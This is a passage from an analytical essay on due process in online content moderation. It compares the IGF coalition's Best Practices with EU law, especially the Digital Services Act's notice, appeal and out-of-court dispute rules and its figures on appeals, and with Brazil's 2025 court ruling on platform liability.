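At the Internet Governance Forum in Paris in November 2018, Zingales explained how the Best Practices might help lawmakers. Three European bills, on audiovisual media, copyright and fairness to business users, would require platforms to have complaint systems. According to the transcript, he said the audiovisual bill would let people appeal against automated decisions but did not specify what due process required of the appeal, a gap the coalition hoped to fill.

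By then it was late to change the bills. The EU signed the audiovisual directive the day after the session. It signed the copyright directive in April 2019, the month in which the coordinators announced the final Best Practices, and the regulation on business users in June. The three laws differ a good deal in how much procedure they set out:

- The revised Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires video-sharing platforms to have transparent, easy-to-use and effective complaint procedures. Member states must also make impartial out-of-court redress available.
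- Article 17(9) of the Copyright Directive requires platforms to handle complaints about blocked or removed uploads without undue delay, with human review of the decision. Copyright owners must justify their requests, and member states must provide out-of-court redress.
- The Platform-to-Business Regulation requires platforms to give business users reasons when they restrict or suspend an account, and normally 30 days' notice before they close it. Platforms must also run a free complaint system and name at least two outside mediators, though small companies are exempt from both of these duties.

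A shop on a marketplace therefore gained a fairly complete procedure in 2019, but Ana would have gained almost nothing, because none of the three laws covered ordinary written posts by private users.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, extended such procedures to private users. It has applied in full since February 2024. The table compares the Best Practices with the text the Council of the European Union (2022) published before the DSA was signed.

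| Issue | Best Practices | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a measure | Before it, as a general rule, and again afterwards | At the latest when the measure starts |
| Use of software | No duty to disclose it | The notice must disclose it |
| Human involvement | Before permanent deletion, if someone requested removal | When the platform decides a complaint |
| Time to complain | Any limit, if clearly stated | At least six months |
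| Choice of outside adjudicator | Left open | The user chooses a certified body |
| Effect of the outside decision | No express duty to carry it out | Not binding |
| Costs | Flexible rules recommended | Free or nearly free for the user |
| Small platforms | No exemption | Exempt from most duties, but must give reasons |

The DSA is weaker than the Best Practices on the timing of notice. It lets a platform remove Ana's post and send the explanation at the same time. The practical difference is small, because practice 7 sets no minimum interval between notice and removal.

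The DSA requires the notice to contain much more. Under article 17, the platform must give the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and why the post broke that rule. It must also state whether it acted on a report of illegal content or on its own initiative, whether software detected the post or helped make the decision, and how Ana can challenge that decision. The same duty covers demotion and the loss of advertising income, neither of which practice 15 mentions. Platforms do not have to send a notice if they have no contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive bulk advertising.

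Article 20 lets Ana complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and the platform may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means". No employee has to look at the post before she complains, so if she never does, software can delete it permanently. Practice 15 would not allow that if someone had asked for the removal. The word "supervision" is also vague, since it could mean an employee reading each complaint or one employee overseeing software that drafts thousands of replies.

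Article 20 is clearly stronger than the Best Practices in one respect. If Ana's complaint gives sufficient grounds to think the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay, a duty the Best Practices do not contain. People who report illegal content can also complain if the platform refuses to act, so software cannot make the final decision on their reports either.

Ana can then take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform (article 21), or go to court at any stage. The body must be independent of platforms and users, and may not link its members' pay to the outcome. It normally has 90 days to decide, three times the coalition's suggested limit. If Ana wins, the platform pays the body's fees and Ana's reasonable expenses. If Ana loses, the platform cannot recover its costs unless the body finds that Ana manifestly acted in bad faith.

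These rules change the adjudicator's incentives. Users choose the body and platforms pay most of the bill, so a body that wants more cases has some reason to favor users over platforms. The law limits this risk through certification and by capping the fees charged to platforms at the body's costs.

Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. Platforms must consider the number of violations, their share of everything the user posted, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. The same applies to people who keep sending manifestly unfounded reports or complaints. Article 23 is more detailed than practice 25 but covers fewer cases, since it does not require a warning before a platform suspends Ana for breaking one of its own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two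 years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms.

The DSA also partly addresses Marcel Leonardi's objection about small companies. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from articles 20 to 23, unless they run a very large platform. Exempt companies must still give reasons under article 17.

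### Complaints and reversals

People use the internal complaint systems heavily. The European Commission reported that by February 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions under the DSA and platforms had reversed 30% of them. According to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, very large platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of them. That count relies on the platforms' own reports, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of it.

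These rates do not measure how often platforms make mistakes overall, because people who accept a decision rarely appeal. A high reversal rate can mean that the appeal works well, that the first decision was careless, or both. But the totals show that millions of people got a decision changed without going to court.

Dispute settlement by outside bodies is much smaller but growing. In the first half of 2025, certified bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. According to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, five bodies have since reported tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions between them, covering all 27 member states.

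The fullest figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). This body, certified in Ireland, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It issued about 10,300 decisions, which took 65 days on average:

| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 |
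| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 |

When reviewers at Appeals Centre Europe saw the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In most cases, though, the platform did not send the content within 30 days, and the Centre ruled for the user without examining it. These rulings may help users very little, because platforms do not have to carry them out, and the Centre still does not receive consistent information on whether they do.

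Suspended users fare worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but by the end of March 2026 reviewers had received the content and made a decision in fewer than 150. Reviewers overturned about a third of the suspensions they decided on. If Ana challenged the account's suspension there, the most likely result would be a default decision with no explanation of whether the platform had been right.

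The process can work when a platform cooperates. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules required. Reviewers recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

Platforms and dispute bodies disagree about why cooperation so often fails. In 2025, a YouTube spokesperson told Courthouse News that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed before sharing user data. YouTube has since sent its first items for review. According to the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), some platforms refuse cases by arguing that article 21 does not cover accounts suspended for the user's "behaviour" rather than for content. The network, which represents certified bodies, wrote that platforms had used this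 argument to exclude thousands of cases, often in standard replies that did not identify the post or the exact rule.

The ODS Network has an interest in a wide reading of the law, since its members need cases and fees. It accepts that the law does not cover some conduct, such as running several accounts to inflate engagement without posting prohibited content. But its argument is convincing for someone who loses an account after several strikes, because each strike was a decision about a post, and a platform should not be able to avoid review by calling the strikes together "behaviour".

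In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had breached the DSA by not letting users explain their appeals or add supporting evidence. Meta denied breaking the law. The finding concerns the core of the right to be heard, because users who cannot explain their appeals have little chance to show that a post was a joke or a quotation.

Regulators, platforms and dispute bodies have been negotiating recommended best practices for outside settlement. One question is what "good faith" requires a platform to send. The gap that Zingales described in 2018 has partly returned, because the law guarantees a procedure but leaves important details to a voluntary text.

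### Regulating the platforms' own rules

In *The DSA as a paradigm shift for online intermediaries’ due diligence* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Zingales welcomed another part of the law as "meta-regulation", in which companies write and run their own safeguards while a public authority checks them and can impose penalties. Under the DSA, very large platforms must assess the risks their services create for society, take measures to reduce them and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commission and national regulators oversee the process.

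Drawing on the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, Zingales listed several benefits of letting companies write their own rules. Companies can fit the rules to their services and change them quickly. They may be more committed to rules they wrote themselves, and they bear more of the cost. The approach also suits problems that regulators do not yet understand well, because it allows experiments and discussion.

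Zingales also saw three weaknesses. Checking so many company rules is expensive, and the DSA caps the annual fee that pays for the Commission's supervision at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. A company with $10 billion in net income would pay at most $5 million, which might not cover the cost of supervising it if it refused to cooperate.

Companies may also practise what Zingales called "stylized compliance", writing rules that satisfy the wording of the law but evade its purpose. Outside researchers and users can help expose this, but researchers may not receive complete data, and the public may wait up to three months to see the audit reports. The standard refusals that dispute bodies describe look like an example of this, although they arise under a different part of the DSA.

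The third weakness is that an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The law bars auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, from selling the company certain other services around the time of the audit, and from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row, but these rules don't remove that incentive. Zingales thought only public auditing could solve this, and that it would need its own protection against regulators becoming too close to the companies.

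Risk assessment matters because some harms are too broad for an individual appeal to address. In Paris, after Natalie Maréchal spoke about targeted advertising and elections, Zingales suggested that "the whole community" might need a way to contest the system itself. The DSA requires large platforms to look for such harms but gives affected communities little control. Its preamble encourages companies to test their assumptions with the groups most affected, but its binding articles do not require this.

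The law is also better at preventing collective harm than at repairing it. Nave (2025), in *Criminal Hate Speech Attributable to Online Platforms*, argued that EU law does not make clear what a platform owes victims when it contributes to criminal hate speech. Members of the Rohingya community, for example, asked Meta for $1 million for an educational project in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Meta refused and pointed to improvements in its moderation. Better moderation may protect others, but it does not compensate the refugees for the harm they suffered.

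### Brazil

Zingales warned in 2022 that other countries might copy the DSA's duties without the institutions that make them work. One example was a Brazilian bill of that time, which would have let platforms create a self-regulatory body to write codes of conduct and monitor compliance. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, with 21 members from government, business, civil society and science, would have issued guidelines and certified the body's compliance. No public authority would have had to approve the codes, and Zingales was most worried that enforcement would fall mainly to the industry. The bill stalled in Congress in 2023.

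The Supreme Federal Court then changed the rules. Under article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025, the court ruled by eight votes to three that this gave too little protection to fundamental rights and was partly unconstitutional. Until Congress passes a new law, liability depends on the type of content:

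| Content | When the platform can be liable |
|---|---|
| Defamation and other offences against honour | After disobeying a court order |
| Most other crimes and unlawful acts | After failing to act on a private notice |
| Paid or boosted content and bot networks | Even without notice, unless it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Mass circulation of very serious content, such as terrorism or child abuse imagery | After a systemic failure to prevent or remove it |

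If the politician called Ana's angry post defamatory, the platform could wait for a court order before removing it. But if the post urged readers to attack the politician's home, the platform could be liable for leaving it up after a private notice.

The court also ordered platforms to adopt self-regulation that includes a notice system, due process and annual transparency reports. Platforms must provide accessible contact channels and have a legal representative in Brazil. But the ruling does not set out what due process requires, and it names no public authority to check the platforms' rules. Zingales saw the first gap in the European bills and worried about similarly weak oversight in the Brazilian one.

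Fair procedure is especially important in Brazil because the new liability rules encourage cautious companies to remove doubtful posts. When a platform removes something as part of its duty to stop very serious content, the person who posted it can ask a court to restore it, but the platform owes no compensation even if that person wins.

Brazil's Congress has since set more specific rules for removing content that violates children's rights, in Law 15.211 of September 2025. Platforms must tell the person who posted the content why they removed it and whether a human or software identified it. They must also offer an accessible appeal with deadlines. These duties resemble practices 9 to 11 but add the disclosure of automation.

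Zingales and co-authors have proposed progressive liability for platforms, which increases with risk. The court's categories are broadly similar, since a platform must do more when it is paid to promote a post than when it only hosts one. The Best Practices take a different approach, setting out how platforms should treat users but not when they should pay damages for what users post.

### Evidence of influence

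Little evidence suggests that lawmakers used the Best Practices. The European Parliament had already called for human review of copyright complaints in September 2018, a month before the coalition published its draft, so human review, the similarity that most suggests influence, need not have come from the coalition. The 2019 regulation on business users is also a closer precedent for the DSA's combination of stated reasons, internal complaints and outside dispute settlement. The EU chose a weaker rule than the coalition's on giving notice before a measure is taken.

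Scholars have also paid the document little attention. In *Civil society's role in constitutionalising global content governance*, Palladino, Redeker and Celeste (2025) analysed 44 documents on content governance and found that the DSA includes some principles that civil society had advanced, such as notice to users and internal appeals. Their list includes both versions of the Santa Clara Principles, but not the Best Practices. It also includes two versions of a charter by another Internet Governance Forum coalition, so work from the forum was not excluded. The omission suggests that the Best Practices were not well known even among people who study such texts, though it does not prove that nobody in Brussels or Brasília read them. Zingales did not mention them in the 2022 analysis of the DSA.
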